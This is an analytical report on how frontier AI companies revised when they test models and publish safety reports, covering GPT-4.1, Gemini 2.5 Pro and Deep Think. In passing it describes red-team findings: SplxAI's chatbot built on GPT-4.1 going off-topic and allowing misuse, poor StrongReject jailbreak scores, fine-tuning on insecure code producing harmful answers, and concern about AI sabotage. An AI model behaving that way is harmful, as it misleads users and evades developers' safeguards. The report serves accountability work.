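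Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. For a model used internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as those from automating AI research. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for "significantly." A model counts as already analyzed if a system card includes an analysis of its risks, so the card's quality matters a good deal.

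Anthropic's policy gives competition as the main reason for the rewrite. It argues that if one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, so Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risks low regardless of what its competitors do. That argument concerns when a company should hold a model back and has little to do with when it should test one, since testing doesn't require a long pause.

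A better explanation for why Anthropic dropped the figure may be that measurement had become harder. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out now required judgments "more subjective than we would like." It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the abilities of Claude Opus 4.5. That trigger has no number either, but it specifies the model for comparison, which avoids the problem with the word "current" in the White House pledge.

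GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* took a mixed view of the rewrite. It argued that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow. But the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Google dropped its figure much sooner. It had planned to put its framework into practice by early 2025, but on February 4, 2025, it published a second version without the sixfold rule or the three-month interval. The rule may never have applied to any model. Google DeepMind (2025) said instead that it intended to evaluate its "most powerful frontier models regularly," along with any model that might represent an exceptional increase in capabilities. Google doesn't seem to have explained why it dropped the figures.

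The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, was more definite. It requires a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." Google's reason was that a material change might alter the risks or undermine the earlier case for accepting them.

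In April 2026, Google added a second condition for retesting. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of a later model version only if its capabilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could materially undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. A much more capable version can therefore skip the full tests if Google thinks that case still holds.

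This is somewhat circular, because the tests are meant to show whether the justification holds. Google tries to solve this by screening models first. It looks at a version's size, origin and benchmark scores, and it may run lighter forms of its danger tests, though it doesn't have to. Screening saves effort, and Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains across several versions add up.

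The definitions in version 3.1 also affect coverage. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, however much fine-tuning separates them. A heavily improved version can therefore go through the two-part test for later versions instead of automatically getting the full assessment required for a new model. Google defines frontier models as those whose general abilities are near or above those of its other models, so a competitor's progress doesn't change what the framework covers. Google may also skip the full assessment for small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

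*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, judged the update an improvement overall, mainly because Google had added a lower tier of thresholds and stronger security. It noted that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited outside accountability, and that this was the only version Google had published without a press release.

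In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the company's twofold rule with a description of the kinds of systems and releases that need testing.

| Company | Original rule | Rule that replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months (September 2023) | Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any release that is "significantly more capable" (July 2026) |
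| Google | "Aiming to" test at every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning progress (May 2024) | Full assessment of a new frontier model, and of later versions if a material improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Test after any rise of more than twofold or a major algorithmic breakthrough (December 2023) | Testing according to the kind of system or release (April 2025) |

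The advantage of Anthropic's and Google's new rules over the old ones is that they concern what a model can do. A fourfold rise in effective compute might make a model much more dangerous or hardly change it. The disadvantage is that words such as "significantly" and "material" have no agreed meaning. A critic with the right data could have shown that Anthropic was late under the old rule, but could now show only that the company's judgment was questionable.

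### A change eight days before a release

A company can also keep its trigger but reduce what it must do when a model meets it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections against theft that its policy required for models above certain capability thresholds. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

The earlier text covered theft by the company's own employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. As a result, from May 14 the standard no longer covered theft by an expert engineer acting without any government's help.

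Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. For biological and similar weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and a jailbreak that works on nearly any request was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. For models that automate AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on anyone taking the weights.

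These are reasonable arguments about what is likely, but they don't resolve the problem. Anthropic itself pointed out in 2023 that someone who stole a model could almost certainly remove its trained refusals with cheap fine-tuning. A single employee who leaked the weights could therefore give many people a model without safeguards, and the company could not patch the leak as it can a jailbreak.

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic would have met the old standard on the day of the release. If it would have, the amendment made no practical difference to Claude Opus 4. If not, the old text would have required Anthropic to use interim measures that gave the same assurance, or to restrict the model. Anthropic was open about the change, and a company may not discover that part of a standard is misjudged until it has to apply it. But a promise about future models provides little assurance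 if the company can narrow the promise in the week before it first applies.

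## GPT-4.1: a release OpenAI said was not a frontier model

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, one day before it replaced its twofold retest rule. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That description was defensible, but it is a much better reason for skipping some of the tests for dangerous abilities than for publishing nothing about safety.

### The release and the following month

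OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on April 14. They were available only through its API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, covers coding, following instructions, long documents, prices and the experiences of early customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote in *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade* that he looked for any discussion of safety concerns and found none.

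OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, quoted the statement the day after the release and argued that OpenAI had promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety results alongside its frontier models.

Later that month, a reporter working on CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* asked OpenAI to clarify its policies. A spokesperson pointed to the coverage clause of the new Preparedness Framework and to the July 2023 wording that limits the White House pledge to models beyond the current industry frontier.

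On May 14, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers. GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for both free and paid users, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). OpenAI still published no system card. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said on X that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with the model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so its safety considerations differed from those for a frontier model. The same day, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results, including some for GPT-4.1.

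### Which models were ahead on release day

Heidecke's comparison with o3 relied on hindsight, because OpenAI released o3 on April 16, two days after GPT-4.1. If a company may compare a new model with one it hasn't released yet, it can describe almost any release as behind the frontier, since it usually has something stronger in development.

Even without o3, OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The launch post compares GPT-4.1 only with other OpenAI models, and two of those, o1 and o3-mini, were already public and did better on many of the tests. Unlike GPT-4.1, both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows some of OpenAI's published scores, in percent.

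| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.2 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 86.9 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Coding exercises (Aider polyglot, submitting only the changes) | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
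| Instructions in long conversations (MultiChallenge) | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| Finding passages in long texts (OpenAI-MRCR, 128,000 tokens) | 57.2 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 22.1 | 18.7 |

GPT-4.1 was the best of the five models at fixing software and finding passages in long texts, but it trailed o1 on everything else in the table. Even in coding, its specialty, its rank depended on the test. ITPro's *OpenAI wants developers using its new GPT-4.1 models* noted that o3-mini led it by 15 points on Aider polyglot, a gap that appears when the models have to rewrite whole files.

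Other companies also had stronger models. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified and noted that OpenAI had left Claude out of its comparison. heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* placed GPT-4.1 behind both Google's and Anthropic's models on coding benchmarks. On MultiChallenge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 51.9 percent. SWE-bench scores depend heavily on the prompts and tools that testers use, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but no plausible correction would have made GPT-4.1 the strongest model overall.

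GPT-4.1 ranked closer to the top among models that don't reason at length. The research group Epoch AI found that it scored highest of these models on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, with 5.5 percent. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 11 percent.

OpenAI's earlier practice makes its explanation harder to accept. GPT-4.5, released in February, trails o1 on six of the seven tests in the table, while GPT-4.1 trails o1 on only five. Yet OpenAI treated GPT-4.5 as a frontier model in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the day after GPT-4.1 came out. It promised there to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", and its examples included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI had therefore published safety findings for every model in the table except GPT-4.1.

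OpenAI had earlier published a system card for GPT-4.5, even though the card reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models.

One possible difference is size. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "large" and "compute-intensive," and a company might sensibly test its biggest model in full regardless of its scores. But OpenAI also announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API in July, because GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many key capabilities and cost much less. Developers who switched to GPT-4.1 moved from a model that had a system card to one that didn't.

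### What the new Preparedness Framework covers

Under Section 3.2, the new framework covers a launch or update if there is "a plausible chance" that it will reach one of the capability thresholds, unless an earlier Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how well the planned protections would work. OpenAI has to judge what is plausible before it runs the full tests, and it did not specify what probability counts. The clause would be quite broad if a 10 percent chance counted, as it would in ordinary English, but OpenAI could also reserve the word for models that it expects to come close to a threshold.

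The section gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own, that substantially advances the frontier, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable
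- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 is "not a frontier model" addresses only the first example, and the section doesn't define the term. The second example probably doesn't apply, because although OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better for powering agents, the model is not itself an agent and didn't advance the frontier much.

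The third example may not cover the model's move into ChatGPT in May. That move gave many more people access, but the examples of a significant change are fine-tuning, releasing the weights and major new features, not a larger audience. The clause also depends on OpenAI having already written reports on the model, and OpenAI had published none for GPT-4.1.

The fourth example depends on the word "unexpectedly." GPT-4.1 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and 35 points higher on AIME. Those are significant increases, but OpenAI may have expected them, since it had set out to build a better coding model. Taken literally, the example excludes large improvements that a company planned. The "plausible chance" test would still cover such a model if it came close to a threshold.

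A footnote narrows the fourth example further. If OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already judged to be below the High threshold, the new model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have risen significantly. At the time, OpenAI considered even its most advanced models too weak to pose severe risks, so the footnote could apply to nearly any model it derived from them.

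OpenAI called GPT-4.1 a new series, but whether it was derived from an earlier model is not public. Outsiders speculated that it was a distilled version of GPT-4.5, or that it was o3 without the reasoning. The footnote would probably apply to a distilled version of GPT-4.5, but it would not apply to a newly trained model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The group has less power over safeguards, where OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. Its members are OpenAI staff, whom the framework doesn't name. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, and that the group's leadership would rotate yearly.

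Outsiders have little chance of checking such a decision. Employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results, but if the group decides that the framework doesn't cover the model, there may be no results to summarize. The group also considers a case only if someone at the company thinks it is ambiguous. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether the group considered GPT-4.1.

Even when the framework covers a model, the public may not see the test results. In Section 5.2, OpenAI promises to publish them only for "major deployments," another undefined term, and allows itself to redact or summarize them. OpenAI could therefore test a model, find it safe and publish nothing because the deployment wasn't major, which would look the same to outsiders as not testing it.

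### GPT-4.1 under four coverage clauses

The White House clause that OpenAI cited in its defense does not cover GPT-4.1 if "current" refers to the day of release. GPT-4.1 led on a few tests and trailed on many, so it was not "overall more powerful" than the industry frontier of April 2025. If "current" refers to July 2023, the clause does cover GPT-4.1, which was far better than the GPT-4 of that summer. OpenAI's defense therefore depends on the release-day reading, which its earlier statements had left open. Citing the clause suggested that OpenAI still considered the pledge relevant in 2025.

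OpenAI's position is weaker under the Seoul definition, which it did not cite to CyberScoop. That definition only requires a model to match the most advanced ones, and it does not include the word "overall". A critic could argue that GPT-4.1 qualified because it matched the leaders at some tasks. For example, OpenAI claimed a record score for it on questions about long videos. But this reading seems too broad, because it would make almost any model with one exceptional skill a frontier model. If the definition requires a model to match the leaders in general, GPT-4.1 did not qualify on the day it was released.

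If the frontier in the Seoul pledge is instead the one that existed when companies signed in May 2024, OpenAI's own claims put GPT-4.1 within the pledge. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month, and it was clearly among the most advanced models of the time. In its launch post for GPT-4.1, OpenAI wrote that the new models outperform GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board."

The launch post may also have partly met the Seoul promise to report on capabilities and limitations. It contains dozens of benchmark scores and a warning that GPT-4.1 can take instructions more literally than earlier models. But it contains no safety evaluations, which the White House pledge requires for the models it covers.

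The first version of the Preparedness Framework, in force on April 14, called for retesting whenever effective compute doubled. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to apply this rule, and the result would also depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-4.1 was so much better than GPT-4o that its effective compute may well have more than doubled. But it was only about as good as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had tested in full two months earlier. Since effective compute is meant to track performance, the increase from GPT-4.5 was probably small. OpenAI's decision seems reasonable under this rule, though nobody outside the company can confirm it. The rule covered when to run tests, so it didn't settle whether OpenAI owed the public a report.

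Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, separately accused the company of quietly dropping a promise between the first framework and the second. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned to be better at dangerous tasks such as bioengineering. Under the new framework, testers should fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. AI safety experts were split on the update as a whole, according to Fortune (2025), and several praised its clearer risk categories.

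Adler objected to how thoroughly OpenAI tests the models its framework covers, whereas the dispute over GPT-4.1 was about whether the framework covered that model. The two are easy to confuse because CyberScoop also described OpenAI as distinguishing between frontier models and fine-tuned ones.

OpenAI defended the release of GPT-4.1 with the new framework, which supports its position best but didn't exist yet when the model came out. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes those models' launch, on April 16, as the first under version 2 of the framework.

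If the new framework had applied, OpenAI's reading would still have been mostly right. GPT-4.1 was worse at science than o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI did not consider capable enough to pose severe risks, so it was unlikely to reach the High threshold in biology. This is less clear for the thresholds that depend on coding. A model is High in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. GPT-4.1 was better than o1 at fixing software, so o1's results are weaker evidence about its coding risks. Still, GPT-4.1 failed almost half the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI was about to release o3, a stronger model whose test results would have given the company some reassurance.

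### What outside testers found

With no report from OpenAI, outsiders ran their own tests. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, built a financial-advice chatbot on GPT-4.1 with eleven security rules, such as not leaking data or producing harmful content. It had already tested GPT-4o with the same instructions. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

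OpenAI had advised developers to give GPT-4.1 more explicit instructions. When SplxAI added the recommended wording to its existing instructions, the problems remained, and some error rates rose. The testers got better results only after they spent four to five hours writing almost 1,400 words of new instructions from scratch.

This comparison is somewhat unfair because SplxAI had written the original instructions for GPT-4o. But it is a good test of what happens when a business switches models without rewriting its instructions, as many probably did. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that OpenAI's distinction between kinds of models was consistent but made little sense for a model it had advertised as a successor to GPT-4o.

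A second group, led by the AI researcher Owain Evans, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on computer code containing security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including questions about gender roles, more often than GPT-4o did, according to *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*. This matters for developers who fine-tune the model on poor data, but it shows little about how the version OpenAI sells behaves. An ordinary system card might not have included such a test.

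Neither result suggests that GPT-4.1 was near a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks, so they don't show that OpenAI misread its framework. SplxAI's result is still relevant to whether a report would have been useful, because system cards also cover refusals and resistance to misuse.

OpenAI's own figures support this point better than the outside tests do. On the Safety Evaluations Hub, GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers to ordinary harmful requests and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test that uses published jailbreak techniques. eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025) reports that StrongReject scores for all the models on the hub ranged from 0.23 to 0.85, which puts GPT-4.1 at the bottom.

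The StrongReject score is deliberately harsh, since it counts only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each request. A low score therefore means that someone who tries many known techniques has a good chance of finding one that works, not that most of them do. Developers had been using GPT-4.1 for a month before OpenAI published the score.

The hub is useful, but it can't replace a system card. It covers four kinds of tests: harmful requests, jailbreaks, factual errors, and whether a model follows the right instructions when they conflict. It has no results on biology, cyberattacks or AI research. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) describes the results as a snapshot and advises readers to consider them alongside the system cards, but GPT-4.1 doesn't have one. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* also pointed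 out that OpenAI runs the tests itself and chooses which results to share.

### The case against a full report

OpenAI's best argument is that a full report on every variant takes a lot of work and may reveal very little. GPT-4.1 was a family of three models, released two days before o3 and o4-mini, which were more capable and needed more attention. If a company's tests show that a stronger model is below every threshold, it can usually assume that a weaker one is too. Requiring a long report on each variant might also lead staff to copy text from one report to the next and readers to lose track of the important ones.

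Mowshowitz accepted much of this. He thought GPT-4.1 posed very little additional risk and assumed that OpenAI's testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini. But he warned that a faster, cheaper model can make some kinds of misuse practical for the first time, and he disliked the precedent. OpenAI had not published even one sentence confirming that it had run its usual tests and found no problems.

The argument is convincing for dangerous capabilities but not for safeguards. A model that is worse at biology than o1 is less likely to help someone make a weapon. But it can still be easier to jailbreak than more capable models, as GPT-4.1's StrongReject score shows. Customers could not tell how well GPT-4.1 resisted jailbreaks from OpenAI's claim that it was not a frontier model.

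OpenAI also had options that took less work than a full report. The new framework relies on automated tests that OpenAI designed for frequent releases, and the company published basic safety results for GPT-4.1 on the hub within a month. It has since made more use of short documents. By late 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed addenda for variants and routine updates, including one for an October 29 update to GPT-6 Luna. In April 2025, OpenAI had published no card for this kind of release.

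## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think: experimental releases and updated models

OpenAI defended not publishing a report on GPT-4.1 by arguing that the model was behind the frontier. Google couldn't say that about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025 as its most intelligent model, so it said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow. In February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing new safety results, and said at first that the system ran on a model it had already tested. The disputes were about when a release triggers a company's obligations and how much a model can change before they apply again.

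### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reports that followed

On March 25, 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free, according to PauseAI. The launch announcement didn't contain the word "safety," Transformer noted that week. Within days, Google extended the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap," TIME later reported.

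On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that more safety information was "forthcoming." The next day, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model before its production launch. She said Google publishes the model card at that launch, and added that it had already run safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

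The documents came out in stages over the next three months:

| Date (2025) | Days after release | What Google published | What it contained about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 0 | Launch announcement | Nothing |
| April 16 | 22 | First model card | A brief section on safety tests, with no mention of outside testers |
| April 28 | 34 | Model card expanded to 17 pages | Results on dangerous capabilities, and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
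| May 9 | 45 | Model card updated for a new version of the model | Results of some repeated cybersecurity tests |
| Late June | About 90 | Technical report | A longer account of the whole model family |

Fortune counted six pages in the first model card, and TIME counted eight. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager." He complained that it left out key results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

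The expanded card of May 9, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was much more informative. It describes tests on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive behavior. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March version of the model solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which are at the level of an experienced professional. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of the company's capability thresholds.

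However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning level that Google sets below its threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google thought a revised version might reach the threshold itself within a few months, so it was preparing a response and planned to test more often. This was probably the most important safety finding about the model, and Google published it after people had already been using the model for weeks.

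Google had said it would publish the technical report "once per model family," after general availability, when a company offers a finished product to all its customers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares the company's technical reports to academic papers on what its models can do and where they fall short. Bankston worried that a single report per family would leave out versions Google had fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

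### Google's defense and the Seoul text

In its defense, Google said that it had tested the model before release, that outside experts had taken part, and that the full report would follow general availability. In the Seoul pledge, Google had promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it. It had also promised to report publicly on the model's capabilities and limitations and to explain how outsiders take part in the assessment, but the pledge sets no deadline for either.

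It is well documented that Google ran some tests before the release, but less clear that these included the dangerous-capability tests. In its statement to Nolan and Kahn, Google mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations." In the model card, development evaluations are tests that Google runs during and after training, and assurance evaluations are checks by staff outside the development team, mostly on matters such as hate speech and child safety. The card covers dangerous-capability tests in a separate section and doesn't give their dates.

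The card also contains an argument that Google could have used if it hadn't finished testing Gemini 2.5. Google relies on the safety margin below its thresholds to cover models it develops between rounds of testing, and it wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any threshold.

The Seoul text doesn't require a company to run its tests on the new model, so this reasoning could count as an assessment before deployment. Google's prediction was also correct. But a prediction from an older model is least reliable when the new one has improved a lot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved enough at hacking to set off the warning. Google therefore had good reason to finish the new tests before giving the model to the public, and it may have done so.

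Bankston suspected from the thin first card that Google was still testing the model in mid-April. He also suggested a more innocent explanation, that Google had finished the tests but had a new policy of withholding the results until the full release. Doshi's account of experimental releases fits the second explanation better.

Outside testing is a weaker defense than it first appears. In August, Google told TIME that its models undergo safety checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of development, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. But it acknowledged sharing the model with the institute only after March 25, so the institute's findings could not have informed the decision to release the first version, though they could have helped with later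 ones.

Testing by the institute after release doesn't clearly break the pledge, since the signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate." But the public learned very little from the outside tests, because Google's card reports only internal results on weapons. Google did not run its own open-ended tests of whether the model could help with chemical weapons, and noted that the outside testers covered chemistry. The card therefore gives no results from the only open-ended chemistry tests it mentions.

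Google's handling of questions about those testers is harder to defend. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing risks, "if at all," so a company could keep the promise by saying that no outsiders were involved. When Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the British or American government institute had evaluated the model, Google didn't answer. PauseAI found that none of Google's reports from April to June named the outside testers or mentioned whether governments had taken part.

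PauseAI considers that silence an explicit violation of the pledge, but calls the late first report a violation of its spirit. This distinction seems about right. Leaving a direct question unanswered for more than four months is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain, though Google could reply that this promise has no deadline either and that it gave the explanation in August.

Neither the Seoul pledge nor the White House pledge sets a date for publishing results, so Google didn't break the wording of either by publishing late. But the same defense would also excuse a report published two years after release, when hardly anyone would still be using the model. Most people who heard the promise in 2024 would have expected a report around the time of the launch, and Google could have said then that it wanted a few months' leeway.

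Some delay in publishing may be reasonable. If a company must publish a full report on launch day, its safety staff may rush the tests to meet the product team's schedule. An unfinished model may also change so much that a detailed report would soon be out of date. But Doshi said that Google had already run its tests, so the label "experimental" could at most explain why Google hadn't published the results.

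The label doesn't explain that very well either. Giving a model to hundreds of millions of people is not a limited release. The first card, published in April, also did not describe a model that Google had improved using feedback. Google explains in a footnote to the May card that the model it had called Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview is the one it now calls Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25). Apparently only the label changed between March and April, so Google could have published the April card in March if the tests were ready.

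### The lawmakers' answer: public access is deployment

On August 29, 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of failing to honor the Seoul pledge. They had signed PauseAI UK's letter to the company's head, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which later reached 63 signatories. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

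The letter asks Google to do three things:

- adopt a definition of deployment under which "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed"
- publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all its future models
- identify, for each release, the government agencies and independent testers involved, and when they did their testing

One advantage of the proposed definition is that outsiders can apply it. They can check whether the public can use a model, but only Google knows whether it considers the model finished. Under this definition, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, whatever it called the release. A private trial with a few dozen testers would not count as deployment, so companies could still get feedback on early versions.

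Some cases would remain doubtful. The letter refers to systems that "anyone on the internet can use," which might or might not include a model available only with an expensive subscription. A company could also admit people from a waiting list in batches until nearly everyone who wanted access had it.

The letter's definition of deployment would not have been enough to get the report published sooner, because the Seoul pledge ties risk assessment to deployment but not the publication of results. If Google accepted that it had deployed the model on March 25, it would have to show that it had assessed the risks by then, but it could still publish the results in June. The letter's request for a timeline is therefore just as important as its definition.

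The letter is somewhat unfair about what Google published. It describes only a "minimal" model card that appeared after a month, but the first card came out after 22 days, and the expanded one contained a good deal of detail about Google's own tests. The lawmakers were right, though, that Google had disclosed almost nothing about outside evaluations.

Google replied in statements to TIME and Fortune but didn't address whether an experimental release counts as deployment. Its safety framework has since moved closer to the letter's position on testing, because Google DeepMind now assesses a new frontier model before its "first external deployment." A free public release would be hard to fit into the framework's exception for small private trials. But this rule, too, covers when Google tests a model, not when it publishes the results.

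### Two other releases in 2025

OpenAI also published late that year. In February 2025, it launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without a system card. According to TIME, OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously, and it published the card 22 days after the launch. Google's first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro was also 22 days late.

The Seoul pledge covers "systems" as well as models, so OpenAI couldn't have avoided it just by calling Deep Research a tool. Critics objected to both releases, but the newsletter Transformer considered Google's the more serious lapse because of how capable the model was. OpenAI had also given Transformer some information about its safety tests on request, while Google had not responded by the time the article came out. Although the comparison doesn't excuse Google, it shows that a delay of about three weeks was not unique to one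 company or to releases labeled experimental.

Google's treatment of Deep Think is a more useful comparison. *Gemini 2.5*, a May 2025 announcement from Google, introduced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google described the mode as "experimental," the same word it had used for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, but this time it held the product back. Google said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" because Deep Think was defining the frontier, and that it would give the mode to trusted testers first.

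Deep Think reached Google AI Ultra subscribers on August 1, a little over ten weeks after Google announced it, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Gemini (Google)*. Its model card has the same date. Safety may not have been the only reason for the wait, because the mode requires much more computing power than ordinary Gemini and Google may have needed time to prepare for the demand. Still, the release followed the process Doshi described in April, with a limited trial, then feedback, then a launch with a model card. Google was evidently able to follow that process for an experimental product when it chose to.

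Google also gave Deep Think its own safety tests and model card, even though the mode ran on a model that already had a card. A little over six months later, the company judged an upgrade to the next version differently.

### The February 2026 upgrade to Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released a "major upgrade" to Gemini 3 Deep Think. AI Ultra subscribers could use it that day, and Google offered API access to selected researchers, engineers and businesses. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, describes the system's scientific uses and test scores but contains no safety results. A document published with it, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), explains how Google measured those scores and also contains no safety results.

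The table compares some of the scores, in percent, with those of Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had released in November 2025.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 31.1 | 84.6 |
| International Math Olympiad 2025 | 14.3 | 81.5 |
| International Chemistry Olympiad 2025, theory | 69.6 | 82.8 |
| Advanced physics (CMT-Benchmark) | 39.5 | 50.5 |
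| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam, no tools) | 37.5 | 48.4 |
| Understanding images and text (MMMU-Pro) | 81.0 | 81.5 |

The gains were uneven, but some were very large. Gemini 3 already had a Deep Think mode before the upgrade, and that mode probably scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, so the improvement from one version of Deep Think to the next may have been smaller than the gains in the table.

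The Midas Project, the watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) summarizes that model's safety. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch.

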